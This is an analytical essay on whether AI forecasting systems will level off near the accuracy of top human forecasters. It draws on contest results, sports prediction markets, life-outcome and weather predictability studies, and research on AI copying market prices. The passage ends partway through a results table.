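Metaculus also compares AI models by running each with the same simple prompt. On this scale the Pros score 36, and the best models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month. The best bots do better than plain models because they have a scaffold. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth around nine months of model progress. The estimate comes from the fall 2025 contest, in which the five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points, or six to twelve months of progress at 0.9 points a month.

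In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten extended the line and added nine months for scaffolds. This put the best AI systems at about 31 and parity with the Pros about six months away. People in the field said the nine-month figure was already out of date and too low. In November, Alexander estimated that general models were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

Progress has been less steady than a straight trend line suggests. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran OpenAI's o3, its clear leader a year earlier, alongside newer models with the same prompt and questions. The o3 bot averaged 8.5 points. GPT-5.2, released about eight months after o3, averaged 8.6 at its high reasoning setting, although the trend implies a lead of about seven points. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 at the high setting but only 4.6 at the standard one, a difference equal to seven months of average progress. The 95% intervals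 extend three to four points either way, so these results don't show that progress has stopped, but they make a precise date for parity hard to believe.

The estimated lead from scaffolds is also uncertain, because bot makers can switch to a newer model during a season while Metaculus leaves its own bots unchanged. In spring, nine of the ten best bots whose makers answered a survey used GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best plain bot used GPT-5.1. Some of the gap probably came from the newer model.

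Even a reliable trend would not show what happens above the human level, because all the models behind it perform below the Pros. A model can approach that level by learning to avoid mistakes that the Pros already avoid. Both sides of the dispute expect this, so it is not evidence for either. Systems with scaffolds do better than systems without them at a given time, so they should reach the human level sooner, but this does not show whether they will pass it.

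There is also a mathematical reason to expect slower gains in the head-to-head score once bots are ahead. A bot that is behind can gain by correcting its own mistakes, however large they are. Once it is ahead, its expected lead is at most the Pros' error in using the information they have, plus the value of anything only the bot knows. On questions where the right forecast is 50%, a perfect forecaster with the same information as the Pros leads by only 2 points per question if they are off by 10 percentage points, and by about 9 if they are off by 20.

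A year of progress at 0.9 points a month would add almost 11 points. For the bots to lead by that much without better information, the Pros would have to be off by about 22 percentage points on every question where the right forecast is 50%. That seems a large error for a group with their record. The head-to-head trend is therefore likely to flatten with the bots ahead, even if AI systems keep improving until they make perfect use of the evidence.

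### What would count as a plateau

A series of ties with the Pros would not be enough to show a plateau. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If better AI made the Pros and the bots more accurate at the same rate, the head-to-head score would stay near zero even though AI forecasting was still improving.

To rule this out, Metaculus could keep old bots running, with the same models and scaffolds but live search, and compare them with new ones. The comparison needs no human forecasters, so it can use all of the roughly 300 questions each season. It would slightly favour the new bots, since an old model's background knowledge goes out of date. If new bots still failed to beat old ones, that would be good evidence that progress had stopped.

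The number of questions needed depends on how much head-to-head scores vary. In spring, they typically differed from their average by about 18 points per question. In summer the figure was about 32, if the Pros again answered around 100 questions. Those figures suggest three conditions for a plateau at the human level:

- **Level with the Pros:** over at least 1,000 shared questions, spread across two years or more, the bot team's average stays within one point of zero. The standard error would be 0.6 to 1 point, so this would rule out a lead of more than about three points.
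- **No progress between bots:** over about 900 questions, the best new bots gain no more than a point on the best bots from two years earlier. The standard error would again be 0.6 to 1.1 points, so a gain of more than about three points would be very unlikely.
- **Continued effort:** during those years, developers go on releasing stronger models and trying new scaffolds, and several independent teams stop at about the same level.

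If only the first condition held, the reason could be better human forecasters, and if only the second held, the bots could be stuck well below or well above them. Even if both held, there could still be a lead of one or two points, which might be worth a lot of money in financial markets. The result would also apply only to the kind of question in the contest. All the spring questions concerned events due by the end of May 2026, so the contest shows little about forecasts for several years ahead.

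At about 300 shared questions a year, Metaculus would need more than three years to reach 1,000. In July 2026, Alexander expected to have a good idea within one year of whether AI would level off, and a decisive answer within two. That timetable is realistic if AI pulls well ahead, because a lead of four points over one year's 300 questions would be at least two standard errors from zero, which is enough to reject a ceiling at the level of the Pros. Continued ties would take longer to interpret, because after two years the interval could still extend 2.6 points either way.

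## The case that the remaining error is chance

Contests may need years to show whether AI forecasting has levelled off, so much of the debate is about whether there is reason to expect it to. One reason would be that the error left in the best human forecasts is mostly chance, which skill cannot remove. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put this view forward in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

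### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The essay's general thesis is that AI, like electricity or the internet, will change society a great deal, but over decades and under human control. An obvious objection is that AI could become far more capable than people at almost everything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this has happened in chess but will happen in few tasks that matter.

They count people's tools as part of human ability, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people with computers and statistics. They think the main limit on such people is speed. A chess program examines millions of positions while a person examines a few, so a grandmaster working with one can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They argue that few real-world tasks reward fast calculation to that extent. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a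 narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

In many other tasks, they continue, performance stops improving because of irreducible error, by which they mean unavoidable error caused by randomness in the events themselves. They think people are already close to that limit in forecasting and persuasion, so they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

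Narayanan and Kapoor add that the prediction applies particularly to teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. These tools would presumably include a program that averages the members' forecasts, or one that looks up how often past ceasefires held. They also admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Suppose people say 90% for events that happen 80% of the time, which worsens their average Brier score on those questions by 0.01. If AI led only because it avoided this mistake, Narayanan and Kapoor might not call the lead meaningful, since a simple formula could correct the human forecasts too.

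Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion requires both that chance causes a lot of the error in forecasting and that trained people make little error beyond it. The first claim is almost certainly true, but it doesn't imply the second. If a perfect forecaster would score 0.10 on a set of questions, trained people might be scoring 0.105 or 0.15, and chance would cause most of the error in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no measurements showing which is closer. Their argument from speed is also incomplete, because a forecast may need little calculation but a lot of reading, and people read slowly.

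In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answering an objection from Scott Alexander. He had argued that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible Brier score. They replied that human ability comes from tools and training, and keeps growing. They added that irreducible error is not fixed either, since better polling makes elections easier to predict. They claim that forecasting does not need as much computation as chess, so well-trained teams with fairly simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that the data allow.

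This version is clearer but harder to test. If the limit depends on the data, an AI system could get past today's limit by finding evidence that people miss. Narayanan and Kapoor must then assume that human teams could find and use the same evidence. They also expect progress in AI to improve both human and AI forecasts. But if the human team may consult the best AI forecaster, AI can hardly beat the team, because the team can copy the AI's answer. The phrase "simple automated tools" in the original prediction suggests a stricter test, in which the team has search engines and spreadsheets but no AI forecaster.

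### Ren and Khoja's 60% forecast

On 30 December 2025, in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, with the humans working without AI assistance. They wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor were on track to be wrong. They described Narayanan and Kapoor as ruling this out for at least a decade, but the original prediction gives no date.

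Their forecast would come true if AI outperformed expert human forecasters, meaning superforecasters, who were working without AI, or if it achieved a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions.

The published evidence does not show that AI met the first condition in time. The best systems on ForecastBench matched the superforecaster median in September, and the Metaculus Pros' summer lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The most striking result in AI's favour was an AI system's first Metaculus Cup win, also in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But a single Cup is too small to show whether AI or human forecasters are better.

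Ren and Khoja's headline question is easier, because it is only about "most trained humans". AI systems that tie with the superforecaster median are probably more accurate than most individual superforecasters, so the forecast may well have come true on this reading, depending on how large a lead counts as meaningful.

AI does not appear to have met the second condition. Dominus found that, as of 11 August, 442 ForecastBench entries had done worse than the market prices they were shown. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none had demonstrably done better. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market.

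Some AI traders seem to beat market prices. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But a trader can pick the few markets with bad prices, so trading profits don't show that an AI is more accurate than the market on a representative set of questions. If the founder's account is right, though, some of the error in market prices was avoidable.

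Ren and Khoja's forecast therefore failed on a strict reading but may have succeeded on a loose one. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but it has barely been tested, because AI was still behind until the middle of 2026. Both they and someone who thinks AI is on its way past the human level would expect a tie at this point. No published contest has used the opponent Narayanan and Kapoor specified, a trained team with simple tools and time to work together. According to Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company has an open invitation to the leading AI labs to compete with its superforecasters, and none has accepted.

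### Football, baseball and films

The most detailed evidence for a limit set by chance is older than language models. In 2010, Goel and colleagues at Yahoo Research asked how much more accurate prediction markets are than very simple methods. They studied American sports and films, which provide thousands of events and have large, well-established markets. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, so anyone who knew something the odds didn't reflect had a strong incentive to bet on it.

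The football data covered 7,152 National Football League games from 1978 to 2008. The crudest method gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, which is how often home teams win. A slightly better one, the win-loss model, also used the two teams' recent records:

**Chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's record − visitors' record) / 2**

A team's record is the share of its last 16 games that it won. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 4 of theirs, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25)/2, or 83%. The formula doesn't include injuries, the weather or who is playing quarterback.

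The researchers compared the methods with the Las Vegas betting market by how well each predicted the final margin between the teams. The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and result, was 13.3 points for the market, 13.7 for the win-loss model and 14.5 for the crudest method. The win-loss model, which has three parameters, was thus only 3% worse than the market.

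Polls were also nearly as accurate as the market. The average forecast in an online contest for football enthusiasts was 1% worse than the market. The researchers also paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, three cents a forecast and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. This poll's error in forecasting the winner was 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the market.

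The pattern was the same in baseball, although experts collect far more statistics on it. Across 19,633 games, the market and the win-loss model both had an error of 0.49 in forecasting the winner, and a method that always gave the home team a 54% chance of winning had an error of 0.50.

The researchers predicted opening-weekend revenue for 97 films from the number of screens and the number of web searches for each film in the previous week. On a logarithmic scale, their error was 6% larger than that of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a market that uses play money. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.99, compared with 1.92 for the market. Predicting the average revenue for every film gave a typical error of a factor of 6.7.

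Goel and colleagues conclude that information has steeply diminishing returns. Two or three basic facts provide most of the achievable accuracy, and the rest of what traders know adds little. They suggest that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction" in general and mention similar findings in politics. For example, statistically corrected polls and a model based on a single voting issue had both beaten the Iowa Electronic Markets at forecasting election winners.

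The football market's predictions showed no steady bias for or against particular teams. A model that combined the market's predicted margin with the identities of the two teams would have corrected such a bias, but its error was 13.3 points, the same as the market's. The market's predictions could still leave out other useful evidence.

The 3% figure understates the market's advantage, because most of the 13.3 points is error that every method shares. The table below instead compares the methods by how much of the crudest method's squared error each one removed, calculated from the published results. The baseball row is approximate because those results are heavily rounded.

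| Forecast | Removed by simple model | Removed by market | Model's gain as a share of the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football margin | 11% | 16% | 68% |
| Baseball winner | about 2% | about 3% | about 60% |
| Film revenue (log scale) | 87% | 88% | 98% |

Goel and colleagues write that two or three parameters capture "nearly all the predictive power". That is right for films, but in football the market removed about 50% more error than the win-loss model did, so the additional information was valuable. Better support for their view is that even the market left 84% of the squared error in football margins unexplained, despite decades of heavy betting.

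### Whether elections and wars resemble sports

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that sports leagues work hard to be unpredictable. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a sport with an obvious result. Alexander's example of such a sport is "heightball", in which the tallest player wins. When most games are close to coin flips, even a large gain in forecasting skill changes a forecaster's score only slightly.

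Alexander also points out that the market's advantage over the win-loss model, 0.4 points on the scoreboard, is half of what the model gained by knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. The post mistakenly calls these percentage points, but the comparison is correct. The argument is weaker for films. Alexander says that 6% on a log scale sounds like a good improvement, but reducing a typical miss from a factor of 1.99 to 1.92 would make little difference to a studio.

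Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams and repeated the football analysis using only games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and a team that had lost at least 9. These games made up 37% of the data. The crudest method's error rose to 15.1 points, while the win-loss model's error was 13.5 and the Las Vegas market's was 13.2. The market's advantage over the win-loss model did not grow when the teams were less equal.

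However, many of these games were not very lopsided. If a team with nine wins plays one with seven, the win-loss formula gives the better team a 64% chance of winning at home and 48% away. Questions about world events can be much more one-sided. Alexander's example is whether the US will bomb Canada in the next month, which any sensible person would put below 1%. The test shows that the result holds for moderately unequal teams, but it doesn't cover probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

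Alexander compares how much the football market and the Metaculus Pros improve on always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The market's error of 0.46 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.46², or about 0.21, an improvement of about 0.04. According to Alexander, the Pros improved on the baseline by 0.13, more than three times as much. Alexander concludes that geopolitics is more predictable than sport and that the limit on sports forecasting can't be applied to it.

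The 0.04 is right for football, but the same calculation gives only 0.01 for baseball. The 0.13 is harder to interpret because 50% is a poor starting point for questions about world events. Most of the dramatic events people ask about don't happen. If 30% of the questions resolved "yes", a person who knew only that and said 30% every time would score 0.21, which would account for 0.04 of the Pros' 0.13.

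Even a fair comparison would not show how much more error could be removed. A gain of 0.13 brings the Pros' score to 0.12, which would be the best possible if every event really had either an 86% or a 14% chance. If better evidence could have justified forecasts of 96% or 4% for the same events, the best possible score would be about 0.04. Alexander's figures show that the limit in geopolitics is looser than the limit in football, but not that the Pros are far from reaching it.

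Alexander had an AI coding tool repeat the 2010 study on recent sports bets from Polymarket and Kalshi, and the tool reported almost the same results. Alexander couldn't follow the tool's reasoning and doesn't vouch for the results. If they are right, sports markets became no more accurate relative to simple models even as trading on prediction markets grew enormously. One would expect this if the markets were already near the limit of their accuracy.

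Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, still holds roughly its view. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in AGI Friday in July 2026, Reeves writes that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. Reeves expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than the best humans, at least over the next couple of years, but concedes in a footnote that a true superintelligence might be an exception.

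Narayanan and Kapoor see forecasting as one of many tasks in which people are already close to the limit. Reeves thinks it is an exception and that AI will become far better than people at most other things. On Reeves's view, AI's failure to surpass people at forecasting would be as uninformative about its other abilities as its failure to surpass them at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. So a plateau in forecasting would support one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument without showing that people are close to the limit in other tasks.

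### Life outcomes

Simple models have nearly matched sophisticated ones outside sport too. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested whether modern machine learning could predict how children's lives turn out. The challenge used data from a long-running study of American families with children born around 2000. By the time the children were nine, the study had collected nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families.

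The organisers held back what happened when the children were 15, and 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. Each team trained its model on the true outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored its predictions on families whose outcomes the team had not seen.

Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best entries reduced squared error by only about 20% for grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her education, marital status and race or ethnicity), and the fourth was usually an earlier measure of the outcome.

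The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, even though they used different methods. That is stronger evidence for a limit than the low scores alone. If each method had missed different patterns, the errors would have differed more, and combining the methods would have helped a lot.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the outcomes were hard to predict, and reported the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Some of the unpredictability came from events after the children were nine, which no survey at that age could have recorded. Some came from things that were left out of the survey or measured badly. The teams also had only about 2,100 families to learn from, too few to find complicated patterns among thousands of variables.

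Only the first of these causes is close to pure chance. A survey with better questions could have recorded some of the missing information, and a larger survey would have made learning easier. A teacher who knew a child at 14 could presumably have predicted the child's grades at 15 better than any of the models. The challenge found a limit on how well anyone could predict lives from one particular data file, rather than from all possible evidence, and none of the 160 teams got past it.

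### Chaos and the weather

Reeves's comparison with next month's weather raises the possibility of a more fundamental limit. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. A forecaster who knows the system's laws can still fail, because no one can measure its starting state exactly. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that this would stop an AI, however intelligent, just as it stops a person.

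Because errors grow exponentially, even a large gain in measurement precision extends a forecast by only a modest amount. Suppose that measurement errors double every two days and that a weather forecast becomes useless once they have grown a hundredfold. That takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Instruments ten times as precise would add only 3.3 doublings, or about a week.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is even harder to predict. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, so measuring ever smaller features extends the forecast by less and less. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the size of the smallest feature measured adds only about 63% as much time as the halving before. If the first halving adds one day, even unlimited precision would add only 2.7 days in total. Such reasoning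 led meteorologists to put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged that figure in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. For twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions so that GraphCast's predictions better matched the weather that followed. The adjustments reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

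Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The experiment estimates how far ahead GraphCast could forecast if it began with a better picture of the atmosphere. This estimate may be too optimistic, since adjusting millions of starting values in hindsight can also hide faults in the model. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running another model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted conditions. Its error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. The adjustments therefore seem to have partly corrected the measurements and partly compensated for GraphCast's faults.

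In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that physical models show. Lorenz's limit is based on that growth, so a model that lacks it will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. If GraphCast has the same weakness, that is another reason to doubt its 30-day result, which may reflect the model more than the weather. The two-week limit is now less certain, but no one has beaten it with a real forecast by this method. Ren and Khoja give a 70% chance that AI systems will be able to build 30-day weather models by 2050.

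Alexander replied to the reader that chaos guarantees a limit but doesn't show where it is. Weather forecasts for six days ahead are much better than they were in 1990, and forecasters can predict some broad features of the climate six months ahead, such as a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). The best human forecasters could be close to the limit on predicting world events or very far from it. Chaos therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that irreducible error exists, but not that people have nearly reached it.

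### Facts that are missing and facts that do not exist yet

Better evidence may raise a limit on accuracy that better methods can't. The Fragile Families teams tried many methods on the same evidence and gained little, while Vonich and Hakim gained a lot by giving the same model better starting information.

Better evidence can help only if it exists when the forecast is made. Tomorrow's weather depends almost entirely on today's atmosphere, which forecasters can measure, and they can learn from decades of global records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Much of what shapes a child's life between nine and 15 has not yet happened when the child is nine, and each family provides only one example to learn from.

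Better forecasting can remove only some of the uncertainty in questions about world events. A week before a central bank sets interest rates, most of its committee members have probably made up their minds, and their speeches and the latest economic data give clues to what they think. A forecaster who read those clues better could still become more accurate. By contrast, the answer to IARPA's question about a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea depended on what one fisherman would do three months later. No search could have found that in advance, although more evidence about how often fishing crews and coast guards fought might have improved the starting estimate.

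Forecasts made long in advance are therefore more likely to be near a limit set by chance than forecasts made shortly before a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of elections shows the difference. A year before the vote, the candidates' later scandals have not happened, and the state of the economy on polling day is not yet settled. The day before, most voters know how they will vote, and the remaining error comes largely from polls that reach the wrong people or get misleading answers.

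A study like the Fragile Families Challenge could show more directly than a contest for the best score whether the remaining error is chance. Organisers would give human teams and many different AI systems the same evidence on several hundred political questions, and check whether they all made large errors on the same ones. They would then add new evidence and see whether the errors shrank. If the shared errors persisted, that would be good evidence that they were due to chance, provided the AI systems did not all have the same blind spots.

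## Limits AI forecasters may inherit from people

AI systems could easily share blind spots because they all learned from much the same human writing. If they do, AI forecasting might stall near the human level even though better forecasts are possible. This idea has three versions, which lead to different predictions.

One possible limit is that AI forecasters inherit people's mistakes from the text they learned from. They would then err on the same questions and in the same direction as people, and extra evidence would help little because they would misread it in the same way. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a form of this argument from research on business strategy. According to that argument, a system trained on existing text can recombine the ideas in it but cannot produce the new theories of cause and effect that some predictions need.

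AI forecasters may also be limited because they simply repeat human forecasts, especially prediction market prices. If so, their scores would cluster near the market's score and drop sharply when the prices were hidden.

The last version comes from Alexander, who suggests in Astral Codex Ten that the human level may be special in itself. He describes no mechanism, but says that if forecasting stalls there, persuasion and research may too. If this version is right, AI will stall near the level of the best people in many unrelated skills.

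### Copying market prices

In the most detailed test of copying, Dominus compared each forecaster's Brier score with the market's on the same ForecastBench market questions. The result depends partly on which questions came up, so Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from each forecaster's own questions, allowing repeats, and measured how much the result varied.

If all 527 forecasters were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still look significantly better by chance under the usual standard. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests, so that only about 5% of the reported findings should be false. After the correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

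The finding that none was better is weaker than it sounds, because if only one system had been outstanding, the test would have missed it however good it was. To be the only one to pass, a forecaster would have needed a p-value of about 0.0001, and 2,000 samples cannot produce one below 0.0005. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was leading on largely the same questions.

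The comparison is also slightly unfair to the forecasters, because the test used a price ten days newer than the one they were given. Dominus writes that they did worse than the price they were given. On the 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. A program that copied the older price would therefore look slightly worse than the market.

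The table gives Brier Index scores for several kinds of forecaster on market questions in August 2026. Always answering 50% earns 50 on this index.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price given | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
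| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from runs in which the Institute gave its own models the same questions with and without the price. The models did little better without the price than if they had answered 50% every time. When they were given the price, their adjustments to it made the forecast less accurate on average than the price alone. Most of the 442 didn't simply copy the price either, since doing so would have beaten many of them.

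Some leading systems stay close to the market price. For one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of it, though many of the prices were already near 0% or 100% and so were easy to match. Dominus warns that a forecast's similarity to the price does not show how the system reached it. More direct evidence comes from the Financial Times test of interest rate forecasts described by Good Judgment, in which the AI system's own explanation for its April 2026 forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

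Copying human forecasts can hide most of an AI system's progress. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80%, the market's estimate is 70%, and the system gives the market nine times as much weight as its own estimate. If its own estimate improves from 60% to 80%, its forecast moves only from 69% to 71%. The avoidable part of its Brier score falls by 0.004, whereas it would have fallen by 0.04 if the system had used only its own estimate. Over a series of such improvements, the system's scores would level off near those of human traders even though its own estimates were getting much better.

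However, copying would stop AI at about 71 or 72 on this scale, below the superforecasters' 75.6. Copying could therefore explain a system that gets stuck below the best people, but not one that matches them, as Cassi's has.

People can know more than the market price reflects. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measures how much a forecaster's probability improves a statistical model that already uses the price to predict outcomes. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, AI models added about 0.001 nats, a unit of logarithmic score, which is like raising the probability given to what happened from 70% to 70.07%. This figure did not grow as the AI models improved. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, equivalent to going from 70% to nearly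 77%.

The human figure comes from only 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. The superforecasters could do their own research, while the AI models answered fixed prompts, some with news articles attached. AI systems that ran their own searches seemed to add a little more than the others, though the preprint calls this result fragile. The comparison therefore shows that people added something to the price and plain models added almost nothing. It doesn't show that the best AI systems of 2026 depend on the price as much as plain models do.

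A more recent example is Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the day before the election, the superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races had a better Brier score than Polymarket's (0.086 against 0.101). These scores assume that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, but the superforecasters would also have led if the Republican won. However, the races were not independent. The superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won in a good year for the party, so much of the lead may come from one correct judgement about the national mood.

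### Shared errors about AI progress

Copying prices cannot explain errors on questions that have no market. Forecasts of AI progress may reveal inherited blind spots, because people and AI systems seem to have made the same mistake. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. That summer, they had given a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize, during 2026.

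AI seems to have solved a problem of this kind in September, though formal validation could take several years (Todd, 2026). Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

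A single surprise proves little about forecasters' judgement. Events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in 20, and a critic who looks through enough forecasts will find some that failed badly. The Millennium result is still some evidence against the forecasters' judgement, because it was ten times as likely if the right forecast was 50% as if it was 5%. But that comparison assumes nobody picked the question because of how it turned out.

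The longer list of misses is better evidence of a shared error, but the misses are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says many early forecasts were too low because it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Anyone who guessed wrong about that would miss on mathematics, programming and revenue together.

Some people also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to 75%. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. Human writing therefore contained forecasts that were too fast as well as too slow, so an AI system that learned from it would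 not necessarily underestimate progress.

The company leaders could also see model results that the public could not. If that is why they did better, the other forecasters erred because they lacked information, and nobody outside the companies could have reduced that error. An AI forecaster with the same public evidence would err in the same direction without having inherited the error from people.

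How forecasters respond to their mistakes can help show whether the cause was a blind spot or missing information. Todd identified two errors in late 2025, doubting the faster trend and misjudging how test scores rise, and then made more accurate forecasts, which suggests the mistake was correctable. Correcting such a mistake is not always easy, however. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra chose a higher number in case progress had sped up. By early March, a model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours.

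The best published data on AI systems' own errors about progress come from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions and posed them to six AI models. When asked when an advance would happen, every model tended to give too late a date. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4, the newest of the six.

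Part of that delay could come from the choice of questions, because Wu and colleagues could include only advances that had already happened. Suppose an advance is equally likely to take one, two, three or four years, so a sensible forecaster's median estimate is two and a half. If the researchers stop collecting data after one year, every advance in the test will have taken one year, and the forecaster will look a year and a half late each time. Advances that took longer than expected would offset these errors, but they are missing from the data.

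One question about the future avoids that problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached that level in May, earlier than any model predicted. But because this happened within a month, nearly any wrong prediction would have been too late.

### Giving people and AI the same evidence

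People and AI models can make errors in the same direction because they share a blind spot or because they lack the same information. Researchers can begin to separate the two causes by giving both groups identical evidence and no chance to look for more. Apart from differences in background knowledge, the irreducible error is then the same for everyone, so any lasting gap in accuracy comes from how they use the evidence.

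If AI wins such a contest, people had not extracted everything from the evidence, so the information-exhaustion explanation is wrong for those people and that task. If people win, the AI has limits of its own. A tie is harder to interpret. When the two sides make different mistakes, both could improve. When they make the same mistakes, the cause could be chance or a blind spot that AI learned from people. A statistical model that has never seen human writing might help distinguish these causes, because it could avoid the blind spot but could not predict chance events.

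Wu and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on 100 advances in AI research. People received the same packets of earlier evidence that GPT-4o had found through a restricted web search, and did better on every type of question.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an advance would happen (accuracy) | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which of four methods would achieve it (accuracy) | 67.0% | 40.0% |
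| When it would happen (score from 0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The date score falls by about 10% for each month of error, so a forecaster who was always about four months off would score 0.65, and one who was always about six months off would score 0.54.

These results show that GPT-4o failed to use evidence that people could use. They are not a good guide to AI in late 2026, because GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023. On the full set of questions, without the evidence packets, GPT-4o chose the right method 53% of the time and GPT-5.4 79%. But newer models were no better at predicting whether an advance would happen. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. People might still lead on that task if the comparison were repeated with newer models.

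The people also had an advantage that the packets could not remove, because they took part after many of the advances had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any advances they recognised, but someone who follows AI would still know roughly how far the field had come, information GPT-4o could not have had.

Csaszar and colleagues avoided this by using events whose outcomes nobody knew. In autumn 2025 they took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and described each one in about 500 words, leaving out its name and the amount raised so far. AI models compared every project with every other, twice, and predicted which would raise more. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, three at a time. Three investors with business school training ranked all 30 projects, working on paper, on camera and without the internet.

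| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best AI model) | 0.74 | 79% |
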